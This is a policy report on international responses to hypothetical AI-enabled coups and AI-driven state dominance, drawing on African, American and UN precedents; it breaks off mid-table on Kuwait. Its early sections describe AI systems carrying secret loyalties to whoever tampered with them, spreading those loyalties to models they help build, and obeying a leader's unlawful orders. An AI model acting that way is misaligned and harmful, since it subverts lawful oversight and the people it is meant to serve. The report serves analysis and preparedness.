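# How the international community could respond to an AI-enabled coup or a state's rapid rise to dominance

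## What an AI-enabled coup is and what a response from abroad must do

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for work that once needed many people's cooperation. Such a coup is still hypothetical. Researchers take it seriously because governments and armies are handing more of their work to AI systems, and because only a few companies and countries can build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A related worry is that the country leading in AI might pull so far ahead that no other country could resist it. In either case, other governments might have only weeks or months to decide how to respond.

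Suppose that the elected president of a country with its own frontier models loses an election and wants to stay. Over the previous few years the government has moved much of its work to AI systems, which process tax records, draft police orders, monitor communications and steer most of the army's drones and ground robots. The president's staff have configured all of them to follow the president's instructions. When the electoral commission declares the opponent the winner, the president has the systems freeze the opponent's bank accounts, cut the commission off from its own network and post armed robots around parliament. Officials who would have refused to sign such orders are no longer asked to sign them. Several generals object, but they command too few soldiers to stop the president. Foreign embassies spend the next four days trying to find out whether the robots were sent to protect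 parliament. By then the ministries are working normally under a president with no legal claim to the office.

### Why coups have needed many people

The president in this example carries out a self-coup, in which a leader who came to office legally seizes unlawful power. In a military coup, officers overthrow the government. In both kinds of coup, plotters have needed other people's help, first to take power and then to run the country.

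Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, explained the first need in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, and they want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the rest will do. A hated government can survive as long as every soldier expects the others to defend it. The plotters have to make soldiers expect the others to accept the coup instead. They seize a radio station, announce that the senior commanders back them, and occupy a few important buildings. When nobody objects, soldiers take the announcement as true. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the other nine tenths prefer the old government, because they have no safe way to find out that they agree.

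Some coups have met the first need but failed because they could not keep meeting the second. Davidson's example is Ghana, where soldiers who had taken power eventually gave it back because discontent had spread through a society whose work they depended on.

AI could remove both needs. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report that identifies three risk factors.

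One is AI that is loyal to institutional leaders, as in the scenario above. A head of state who wants to rule unlawfully today must keep a coalition of human supporters and offer them some justification. AI systems that follow the leader's instructions make that coalition unnecessary. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect the same of their comrades, but that current law might well allow the army to program robots to obey the commander in chief. If so, preparations for a coup could be legal until the day of the coup, and from abroad they would look like ordinary military procurement.

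The next factor is secret loyalties, where an AI system seems to serve its users or the law but in fact serves whoever tampered with it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* compares such systems to human spies and describes how a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build, until some of these reach the armed forces. Davidson thinks that plotters would need to corrupt only 10 per cent of systems if the other 90 per cent had instructions to stay inactive during a constitutional crisis. This is the same logic as Singh's, with machines in place of hesitant soldiers.

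The remaining factor is exclusive access to capabilities. Self-coups are usually long struggles in which courts, legislators and opposition parties sometimes win. Davidson recalls, for example, that Venezuela's future autocrat spent time in jail. A leader who had much better AI than the opposition, and could deny them access to it, might win every time. Some of this inequality already exists, since developers use certain models internally without releasing them.

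If a coup depends on what soldiers expect of one another, foreign governments can affect the outcome by quickly declaring, while the soldiers are still choosing sides, that nobody will recognise the new rulers. Sanctions can work in a similar way on the civil servants, bankers and engineers whose labour the new rulers need. Both put pressure on people who might defect. A ruler served by obedient machines depends on fewer such people, so outside pressure would have to fall more on what the machines need: electricity, spare parts, and compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI systems.

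### Three emergencies

A coup in one country is only one of the emergencies foreign governments might face, and a response that works against it may be useless in the others.

When a group seizes its own state, outsiders can normally point to a breach of law and support the displaced parliament or election winner. The new rulers also start with power over only one country. As 80,000 Hours notes, no single institution makes all the important decisions in the world today, so capturing a government may still leave them far from dominating everyone else.

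A company may gain power over governments without any identifiable breach. 80,000 Hours gives an invented example. In 2029 an American developer called Apex AI automates AI research, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a council on which Apex holds three of nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of the compute for American AI, but the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict collapse if the merger fails, and the attempt to block it is abandoned. By 2035 the executives could take over openly but see no need to. A foreign minister who grew worried in 2032 would naturally call the American government, which had lost control and might not know it.

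When a state outgrows all others, the danger is that it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, refers to complete world domination. One route is military. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect the first actor with superhuman AI to automate AI research, widen its lead ever faster, and then develop weapons that could cheaply neutralise every opponent's defences, including nuclear deterrents.

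The other route is economic, and Davidson works it out in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep their relative size for ever. But if AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, and growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson's simplest model is

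Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment equals k times the current size of the economy, so the bigger of two economies always grows faster. Give one bloc 60 per cent of world output and the rest 40. By the time the first bloc has grown tenfold, the rest has grown two and a half times, and the first bloc's share has reached 86 per cent.

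Countries that trade with one another grow as a unit, so the leader has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson finds it plausible that a lead in AI would raise its share above half, and together with its allies it already has more than half. In this scenario, no country attacks another or violates an international norm, so other countries have no event to condemn.

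Davidson takes very seriously the objection that countries behind the frontier can catch up by copying what the leader had to discover, as many have in the past. To prevent this, the leading government would have to stop its companies from making many profitable sales and guard its secrets far better than any country now does. An American government answerable to voters and businesses would struggle to do that, and many Americans would not want it to.

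A group that had seized one state in a coup might want that state to dominate the rest, and could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy for that purpose. A coup in the leading AI country would remove the domestic opposition that otherwise keeps technology flowing abroad. Foreign governments that had treated the coup as an internal affair would later have to deal with its leaders from a weaker bargaining position. Dominance may also put a state at risk of a coup, as Amadori and colleagues consider it unclear whether a state that won an AI race could remain stable internally.

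People disagree about how much time diffusion would give other countries. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks and spying would dwindle once AI systems did the research, since no human would hold the important secrets. The reader argued that with a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small nation could then outgrow the world, provided other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo. On this account, the outcome depends on what other countries do and whether they act early.

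### Four tasks and the response window

In any of these emergencies, outsiders have to detect what is going on, agree on what has happened, decide on a response, and act.

Detection means that someone abroad recognises evidence good enough to show others. The early signs of a self-coup would be in procurement contracts, officials' instructions to government AI systems, and the departure of people who used to approve orders. If a state were on its way to dominance, the early signs would be in the speed of research inside a handful of companies. Even people who have full access to an AI system and test it rigorously may miss its secret loyalties.

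Agreeing on what is happening is a separate task because governments can describe the same facts differently. The president in the scenario would claim to be defending the constitution, and some foreign governments would find it convenient to believe this. A company or ruler with control over news, search and AI assistants could make the facts even harder to establish. Where a state is merely growing fast, governments have no common standard for when growth becomes an emergency.

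Deciding requires a person or body with the authority to choose a measure, and acceptance from the countries that will bear its burden. Acting means carrying out the measure so that it takes effect, and how long that takes depends on the tool. Governments can refuse recognition in an afternoon. A ban on chip exports takes longer to have an effect because the chips already installed keep running. Sabotaging data centres would work faster than an export ban but would risk war.

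All four tasks must fit into the response window: the time between the first usable evidence of a power grab and its consolidation, the point after which those who seized power control the state firmly enough that outside pressure is unlikely to remove them. If W is the length of the window, a response is in time when

t(detect) + t(agree) + t(decide) + t(act) < W

The tasks can overlap, so the sum may overstate the time needed, but a fast decision still helps little if agreement took too long. Governments can prepare by shortening the left side, for instance by agreeing in advance on a trigger, a condition that starts a response once it is met. They can also lengthen W by making sure that would-be rulers still need people and supplies they do not control.

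AI could shrink W without changing the left side. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to settle his answer to the Soviet ultimatum. Human thought, negotiation and official timetables would not speed up to match. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a key American meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings 15 days ahead. AI advisers could help governments think faster, but they would not shorten a treaty body's notice period.

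### Whether the shift would be sudden

There is a serious case that power will not shift this quickly. Amadori and colleagues call the views behind it the "replacement doctrine". On these views, AI will take over many human tasks and do them faster and more cheaply, but it will not produce a weapon that lets one actor prevail over all the others, and existing economics and geopolitics will still apply. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "Not much" first among the things that might follow the invention of human-level AI. In that scenario, progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and governments cope.

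Much of the support for this view comes from how readily AI and its benefits spread. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. According to Forethought, OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside any one country, so an American company that wants the full value of its AI has to sell its services to, say, German manufacturers, who then build the new machines in Germany. Despite its concern, 80,000 Hours accepts that equally powerful AI could end up in many hands and notes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not necessarily permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment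 must explain why the available means of correction would fail.

If all this is right, foreign governments will have years to notice a state or company becoming too powerful, and ordinary diplomacy, trade policy and competition law may be enough. Emergency mechanisms would then produce mostly false alarms, and a false alarm about a nuclear-armed state is itself dangerous.

The disagreement is largely about how much AI speeds up AI research, because that speedup could turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close. Experts were divided on this in 2025. *When AI Builds AI*, the record of a workshop held that July by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contrasts observers who expect full automation and rapid acceleration with others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

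In 2026, people at the AI companies differed publicly on how close recursive self-improvement was. At a summit in Berkeley around the start of August, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said that current technology was far from true recursive self-improvement, meaning a model that redesigns its whole architecture and develops new models on its own. Two other speakers, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, expected it in 2027 or 2028, according to 鲍 in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. Sekhon also called recursive self-improvement the core investment case for the industry's capital spending, so none of the three is a disinterested forecaster.

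In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This conflicts with Sekhon's account partly because the newspaper uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which Sekhon would count only as a precursor. The statements fit a world where AI already helps a good deal with AI research but has not yet given anyone a runaway lead.

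That is somewhat reassuring about the risk of one state outgrowing all others, but much less so about a coup. A president can fill the ministries and the army with loyal AI systems even if ten other countries have equally good models. Preparation for a coup may well be gradual, as it was in past self-coups, where observers struggled to say when the old legal order had ended. Outsiders would then have plenty of time to respond, but no obvious point at which to act.

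For the economic race, the research organisation RAND has published a model that covers both slow and fast futures. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows a leading and a lagging bloc and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Imitation narrows the gaps. Feedback widens them, because better AI finds more uses, and more use yields experience that improves the AI. If AI does not improve itself and hardware is plentiful, a lead keeps growing only when

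βρ > λₓλ_z

where β is the strength with which use improves quality, ρ the strength with which quality increases use, and the two λs the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, each covering 20 years, with widely varying assumptions. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's. In the rest, the leader pulled ahead so slowly that it was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. These shares are not probabilities, because most runs assumed from the outset that a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. Sytsma drew the parameter for self-improvement evenly from a range that is five-eighths positive. Self-improvement was present in 96 per cent of the hundredfold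 cases, which still took about ten years on average to reach that gap.

The follower's options depend on the mechanism and on timing. In Sytsma's model, the follower responds once the leader's income is five times its own, with a strong package of measures that restrict the leader's access to advanced compute and its ability to build more hardware. Without self-improvement, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases that would otherwise have reached one. With self-improvement, it did so in under 12 per cent, and where it failed it delayed the gap by a little over a year. Applied much earlier, it worked about 25 per cent of the time. The model leaves out alliances and all non-economic competition, so it cannot show what a coalition or the use of force might achieve. Because a fivefold income gap is a late signal, Sytsma advises governments to watch instead how fast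 the leader is deploying AI, how much it is investing in hardware and how much its models learn from use, and to have their options in place before those figures start to rise.

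## How African states respond to coups: Gambia, Niger and Benin

Africa has the most developed standing rules against coups. In 2000 its governments agreed on what counts as an illegal change of government and how they would respond to one. They have since applied the rules to crises that lasted weeks, days and hours, with very different results.

### The procedure

The basic steps come from the Lomé Declaration, which the Organisation of African Unity (OAU) adopted in 2000, two years before it became the African Union (AU). The declaration covers four situations: a military coup against a democratically elected government, mercenaries replacing such a government, rebels replacing one, and an incumbent government refusing to hand over power to the winner of a free and fair election. The fourth would cover a president who loses an election and has armed robots surround parliament to stay in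 power.

The response then runs in this order:

1. The organisation's chairman and secretary-general condemn the change publicly and at once, and warn the perpetrators that it will not recognise them.
2. The organisation's security body holds an urgent meeting, and the country loses its seat in the main decision-making bodies.
3. The perpetrators get up to six months to restore constitutional order. Meanwhile the secretary-general gathers facts and sounds out their intentions.
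4. If they refuse, member states impose targeted sanctions, such as visa bans, limits on official contacts and trade restrictions.

The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, which binds the states that have ratified it, adds a fifth situation, in which a change to the constitution or the law infringes the principles of democratic change of government. It also bars perpetrators from taking part in the elections that restore democracy, allows them to be tried and permits punitive economic measures. The AU's Peace and Security Council suspends a state only after finding that diplomacy has failed, and the suspension then takes effect immediately.

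West Africa's regional bloc, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), goes further. Its *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001) declares zero tolerance for power "obtained or maintained by unconstitutional means". The sanctions start with minor diplomatic penalties, such as refusing to hold meetings in the country, and end with suspension. The authority to use force comes from an earlier agreement, the *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention Management Resolution Peace Keeping* (1999), which covers the "overthrow or attempted overthrow" of an elected government. Because this includes attempts, ECOWAS can send troops before the plotters have won.

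Most of the procedure is too slow to keep a government in office. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who maintain a standard dataset of coups, count a coup as successful once its perpetrators have controlled power for seven days. By that measure, almost all of a six-month deadline period comes after the coup has succeeded. The deadline may help bring about elections later, but the bloc has to rely on early condemnation and force to keep the government in place.

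### Gambia: six weeks and a fixed date

Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled Gambia since a coup in 1994, lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow and conceded the next day. On 9 December he withdrew his concession and demanded a new vote. Several West African presidents visited him on 13 December to persuade him to accept the result, and ECOWAS then threatened to use force if he stayed beyond the end of his term in January.

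Jammeh declared a state of emergency on 17 January 2017. Two days later Barrow took the oath of office in the Gambian embassy in Dakar, Senegal, and asked for outside help. Senegalese troops crossed the border that evening. The head of Gambia's army had said his soldiers would not fight them. The troops then halted while the presidents of Guinea and Mauritania negotiated, and on 21 January Jammeh flew into exile.

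The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a playbook the American think tank published for US officials in July 2026, classes this as a self-coup that outsiders reversed. The outsiders had 43 days between Jammeh's change of mind and his departure. They also had an unusually clear trigger for action, because the constitution fixed the day his presidency ended.

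### Niger: an ultimatum that expired

On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard in Niger detained President Mohamed Bazoum. The guard's commander, General Abdourahmane Tchiani, declared himself head of state two days later. On 30 July ECOWAS imposed heavy sanctions and threatened to use force if the junta did not reinstate Bazoum within a week.

ECOWAS's threat to use force in Niger weakened almost immediately. On 31 July the military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on themselves. Nigeria would have had to supply most of the troops, and on 5 August its Senate urged the president to seek a peaceful solution. The deadline passed on 6 August without an attack. ECOWAS ordered its standby force to assemble on 10 August, but the force never entered Niger.

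By Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, the coup had succeeded before the ultimatum ran out. The week that ECOWAS gave the junta to back down also gave it time to find allies and rally the public. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Nigeria's border closure and the ECOWAS sanctions angered many people in Niger. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug* describes a similar pattern across the recent West African coups, in which civilians helped consolidate the new regimes against international opposition. Tchiani's government turned to Russia, forced American troops to leave and repeatedly delayed elections. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions in February 2024. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left the bloc in January 2025.

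### Benin: a response within hours

At dawn on 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin attacked the homes of President Patrice Talon and senior officers in Cotonou, the country's largest city. Other soldiers, led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, stormed the state television station and announced that they had removed Talon and dissolved the government, DW reported. They complained about insecurity in the north and the exclusion of opposition candidates from the coming elections, according to International IDEA's *Benin* (2025).

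Talon escaped capture, and his government sent two requests for help to Nigeria, Benin's much larger neighbour. One was a diplomatic note from the foreign ministry asking for immediate air support. The Nigerian presidency announced that day that Nigerian jets had taken control of Benin's airspace and helped to dislodge the plotters from the television station and a military camp (State House, Nigeria, *President Tinubu Commends Nigeria’s Armed Forces for Protecting Democracy in Benin Republic*, 2025). The Council on Foreign Relations also reports air strikes on the plotters' positions. France supplied intelligence, and loyal troops regained control the same day.

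ECOWAS issued two statements on 7 December 2025. The first condemned the coup attempt in Benin and offered the standby force. The second, issued after the heads of state on the bloc's security council had conferred, cited the 1999 protocol and ordered the force to deploy at once, with troops from Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Ivory Coast and Ghana. The ground troops arrived too late to decide the outcome. On 11 December, Benin's foreign minister said they numbered about 200 and were helping with the sweep that followed, according to The Standard's *200 W.African troops aiding Benin in post-coup 'clean-up'* (2025).

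Nigeria acted before its Senate had considered sending troops, and the crisis was over before the Senate could have voted. Peoples Gazette's *Failed Coup* (2025) reported that President Bola Tinubu's request for approval reached the Senate on 9 December, two days after the jets flew.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Gambia 2016–17 | Niger 2023 | Benin 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from the lawful leader | Yes, once Barrow had taken the oath abroad | Yes, from a president in detention | Yes, within hours |
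| Forces inside the country | Army would not fight for Jammeh | Guard led the coup and the army accepted it | Guard and most of the army stayed loyal |
| Stronger neighbour | Senegal, willing to invade | Nigeria, unwilling to invade | Nigeria, willing to strike from the air |
| Unity in the region | No member backed Jammeh | Mali and Burkina Faso backed the junta | No member backed the plotters |
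| Result | Reversed in 43 days | Consolidated | Collapsed the same day |

A request for help is evidently not enough. Bazoum appealed to the world in a newspaper article he wrote in captivity, and nobody came to free him. Niger and Benin differ more clearly in what the president's guards did. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, collected data on what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters who captured the leader were significantly more likely to succeed. The findings also suggest that a separate presidential guard makes capture less likely, though this protection fails if the guard changes sides, as it did in Niger. A leader who is still free can contradict the plotters' broadcast, give orders and sign a request for foreign help.

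It is hard to know how much foreign help mattered in Benin. At a press conference on 18 December, Talon praised the National Guard's loyalty and described an attack by a few rogue soldiers that was "not really a coup d’état", according to Sahara Reporters' *President Talon Reveals How Benin Republic Foiled December 7 Coup* (2025). He had reason to play down the rebellion, and Tinubu had reason to exaggerate Nigeria's part in ending it. The attempt might have failed even without Nigerian jets. If so, Benin is mainly evidence that outsiders can act within hours, and weaker evidence that they saved the government.

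Regional unity had also become easier to achieve, since the three juntas most likely to object had already left ECOWAS. But Nigeria's strength has limits. *Benin coup attempt exposes Nigeria's waning power* (Jamiu, 2025) describes the rescue as taking place while Nigerian influence was fading and competition from foreign powers was growing.

### Deciding whether a coup has happened

In Benin the plotters settled this question themselves by going on television. Other cases are murkier, partly because the word covers several kinds of event. The Council on Foreign Relations distinguishes four:

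- In a coup d'état, officers or other members of the state apparatus, with military backing, try to unseat the sitting executive.
- In a palace coup, one faction of the ruling group displaces another, as when Qatar's crown prince took power from his father in 1995.
- In a succession crisis, the leader has died or left and it is unclear who is in charge, as in China after Mao Zedong's death in 1976.
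- The fourth kind is the self-coup, which Jammeh attempted.

Powell and Thyne's (2011) definition of a coup excludes mutinies that leave the chief executive in place. They do not count the events of 1959 in Argentina, for example, when military pressure forced out President Frondizi's cabinet but left him in office.

Labeling a takeover a coup can have legal consequences for the United States. Section 7008 of its foreign aid law bars direct aid to a government after the military has deposed a duly elected leader. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if American officials invoke it too early, they can turn an unstable attempt into a completed coup. Soldiers who are still choosing sides may take this to mean that the plotters have won. If officials wait too long, or never decide, they appear to accept the new rulers and weaken the norm against coups.

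Foreign governments have tended to wait before declaring a coup. The United States took 25 days to declare one in Burkina Faso in 2022 and 76 days to apply its coup-related aid restrictions to Niger. After the Egyptian army removed an elected president in 2013, the United States avoided deciding whether this was a coup because it wanted to preserve the security relationship. Governments have stronger reasons to leave the question undecided when they need the country more.

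The African rules have a different weakness: the officials who enforce them are incumbents. They can easily condemn a general who storms a palace, but when a president rewrites the constitution to stay in power, some of them may have similar plans. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé changed the constitution to seek a third term, and ECOWAS imposed sanctions only after soldiers overthrew him in 2021. In 2022, opposition from Togo, Senegal and Ivory Coast kept proposals to reform the 2001 protocol from reaching a summit, according to civil society groups quoted in Blueprint's *Sanction regime against violations of term elongation*. In *A ruler’s shield*, Odinkalu (2025) asks whether the norm against unconstitutional changes of government has come to protect rulers. This gap is serious for AI-enabled coups because most of the preparation may be lawful.

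### The American playbook

The Council on Foreign Relations sets out four strategies for a government watching a coup abroad.

**Monitoring** means stating a position and talking to all sides without taking decisive action, as the United States did when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin rebelled in Russia in 2023. **Containing** means accepting that the new rulers are in charge and bargaining over terms such as the former leader's safety and a date for elections. **Restoring** means trying to return the lawful leader to office, as in Gambia and Benin. **Transforming** means using the upheaval to create a new political order, as outsiders attempted in Sudan in 2019.

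Whether to try to restore constitutional order or contain the new regime depends on whether the plotters have consolidated power. Isolating them is essential until they have, because negotiations could make them look like a government. Once they are entrenched, isolation rarely produces a transition, and officials have to deal with them. A threat of force usually works only if action follows it, often with ground troops. Offering exile or amnesty can also help. Jammeh accepted exile, and Haiti's junta accepted both in 1994 as an American-led force prepared to enter the country. Such bargains save lives but may encourage the next plotter, and they are hard to reconcile with the African Charter, which forbids its parties to give perpetrators sanctuary.

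The playbook also has a timetable. In the first 12 hours, officials find out where the leader is, who controls what, and whether their own citizens are in danger, and they issue a holding statement. Between 24 and 72 hours, they consult allies and regional bodies, settle on an initial strategy, counter false information and list the aid that a coup finding would affect. By the end of the first week, they have consulted Congress and sent the secretary of state a memo with a proposed approach. From day 7 to day 30, they announce and carry out the strategy, including any decision under Section 7008, and after that they manage the consequences.

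On this timetable, Washington would still have been choosing a strategy when Benin's coup ended. The playbook partly addresses this by advising governments to prepare contingency plans for the countries that matter most to them, and to act while democracy is still eroding, when their influence is greatest. It also warns that false stories, amplified by AI, can strengthen plotters within hours. A response that starts with a day of fact-finding is therefore vulnerable to false stories that spread during that day.

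### What foreign reactions do to a coup regime

Statistical research is mixed on whether condemnation helps. Thyne and Hitch, in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, argue that coup leaders respond to the incentives that outsiders give them. If democratic governments support them, they have a reason to hold elections, which keep that support coming and make them more legitimate at home. Condemned leaders instead tend towards authoritarian rule to survive. Condemnation could therefore help in the first hours, when it may stop the coup, but do harm a month later.

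The working paper *Electoral Reversals* gives more weight to pressure. It compares countries after coups and finds that, since the end of the Cold War, those most dependent on Western aid have been the first to hold competitive elections. This is consistent with the idea that donors can bring elections forward, but it doesn't prove it, because aid-dependent countries also differ from others in ways that might explain the result. Donors also have less influence now that Russia and China offer alternatives. Elections are an imperfect measure of success too, since the generals who seized power in Gabon in 2023 and Guinea in 2021 both later won presidential elections.

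Both findings concern what happens once plotters are in power, so they are more relevant to containing a coup than to reversing one. They also depend on the new regime needing something from abroad. A country with its own frontier models, chips and capital markets would need much less than a poor country that relies on aid, and other countries might depend on it.

### A coup in a country leading in AI

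A response like the one in Benin would be harder to start against an AI-enabled coup. A president with obedient AI systems has less need to announce the coup on television, so foreign governments would lose the clearest evidence they now get. They could still recognise a refusal to leave office after an election. A company that gradually gained control of a government's decisions would fit none of the five situations in the African rules.

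There would also be no body like ECOWAS ready to respond to a coup in the United States or China. The United States belongs to the Organization of American States, whose 2001 democratic charter covers interruptions of the democratic order but prescribes no automatic response. China belongs to no regional body with comparable rules. The NATO treaty affirms a commitment to democracy, but it has no clause on coups, and its mutual defence guarantee covers only external threats. NATO did not act over the coups in two of its members, Greece and Turkey, which were both valuable to its defence against the Soviet Union. A member that supplied everyone else's AI would be even harder to confront. The United Nations generally treats coups as internal matters.

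Of the conditions that helped in Africa, an invitation is the most likely to still be available after an AI-enabled coup. An election winner could take the oath in an embassy abroad, as Barrow did, and other governments could recognise the new president the same day. This would give them a lawful leader to deal with and might sway undecided officials and officers at home. These steps would be worth preparing in advance, since a displaced leader might lose access to communications within minutes.

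Support from loyal forces is much less certain in an AI-enabled coup. In Gambia, soldiers declined to fight for a president who had lost an election, but drones that follow the president's instructions would fight. In Benin, the president's guards chose to keep protecting him. If AI systems run the presidential guard, the outcome depends on whose orders they follow, which outsiders would probably not know beforehand.

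The United States and China have no stronger neighbour that could intervene against a coup as Nigeria did in Benin, and nuclear weapons would deter most countries from trying. When Prigozhin's men marched on Moscow, the United States told the Kremlin that it was not involved and called the crisis an internal Russian matter. Outsiders also kept their distance during China's succession struggle in 1976.

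International unity would be fragile for the same reason as in Niger, but on a larger scale. Niger's junta could turn to Russia for protection, while rulers in a leading AI country could themselves offer protection and cheap access to their models and chips to any government that recognised them early. Some governments would accept, and others would put off deciding, as the United States did after the coup in Egypt.

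The African approach better suits a smaller country that buys its AI abroad and has stronger, democratic neighbours. A displaced parliament there could still call for help from a force able to provide it. If the ministries' AI systems ran in a foreign company's data centres, the company might also be able to cut off the usurper's access before any troops arrived.

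## The UN Security Council: Kuwait in 1990 and Ukraine in 2022

The African rules bind only African governments, whereas the United Nations Security Council can give orders to almost every government in the world. Five of its 15 members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council condemned the invasion the same day and later authorised the war that reversed it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, eleven members voted to demand a withdrawal, but Russia used its veto as a permanent member to block the resolution.

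### How the Council acts

If the Security Council determines under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order measures short of force under Article 41. These include cutting off trade and communications, so an order could presumably cover chip exports and the data links that carry AI services. If the Council judges that such measures have failed or would fail, it can use armed force under Article 42. Under Article 25, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, including those they opposed.

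The UN Charter provides for member states to keep troops ready for the Security Council. Governments never made the agreements needed for this, so the Council instead authorises willing countries to fight.

A resolution needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain. Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but nobody can veto them.

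The Council can do all this quickly. Each member must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so a meeting can start within hours of an emergency.

### When a coup becomes the Council's business

Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". How a country replaces its government is normally such a matter, even when the change breaks the country's own law. But the same article makes an exception for enforcement measures, so once the Council has found a threat to the peace, a government cannot invoke Article 2(7) against sanctions or force. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council has wide discretion in finding one.

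The Council used that discretion in Haiti, where soldiers overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in September 1991. In June 1993 it imposed an arms and oil embargo, citing the danger that more Haitians would flee to neighbouring countries and a request from Haiti's lawful government, and stressing that the circumstances were exceptional. In July 1994 it authorised a multinational force to remove the junta. The Council on Foreign Relations lists Haiti among the coups that were reversed, but the reversal took three years, even though Haiti was small and poor and had no protector among the permanent members. After the army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, the Security Council imposed no arms embargo. In June 2021 the General Assembly recommended that countries stop arms from reaching Myanmar, as Gaston, Nickel and Hinkhouse (2026) recount in *General Assembly Responses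 to Conflict and Crisis Situations*, a United Nations University study of 46 crises.

A government that wanted the Council to act against an AI-enabled coup would therefore have to show that the coup endangered other countries. Several kinds of evidence might do:

- Nobody can say who commands the country's nuclear weapons.
- The new rulers are using AI systems for cyberattacks abroad, or massing drones on a border.
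- Large numbers of people are fleeing.
- Hospitals, banks or power grids in other countries depend on AI systems that the plotters now control.
- A foreign government planted the secret loyalty that made the coup possible.

A request from the lawful government would strengthen any of these arguments, but the evidence for them may be hard to get in time. A president who has quietly reconfigured the ministries' AI systems may not have harmed anyone abroad in the first week, and the new regime may have consolidated power by the time the harm is visible.

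Article 34 allows the Council to investigate a dispute or a situation that might cause international friction. A permanent member can normally veto an investigation as well. Under Article 27(3), a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but a government under suspicion could argue that a change of leadership at home does not make it a party to a dispute.

The case for Council action would be harder still to make against a state that is simply outgrowing all others. The Council could in principle call such growth a threat to the peace, but the state would probably be the United States or China, either of which would veto the resolution.

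### Kuwait: a decision in hours, a war in months

The Council adopted twelve resolutions on Kuwait in just under four months, according to a list by the Associated Press. These were the main steps:

| Date | Decision | Votes for, against and abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 1990 | Condemn that day's invasion and demand withdrawal (Resolution 660) | 14–0–0, Yemen not voting |
| 6 August | Impose a trade and financial embargo (661) | 13–0–2 |
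| 9 August | Declare Iraq's annexation of Kuwait void (662) | 15–0–0 |
| 25 August | Allow navies to enforce the embargo (665) | 13–0–2 |
| 25 September | Extend the embargo to air cargo (670) | 14–1–0 |
| 29 November | Authorise force unless Iraq complies by 15 January 1991 (678) | 12–2–1 |

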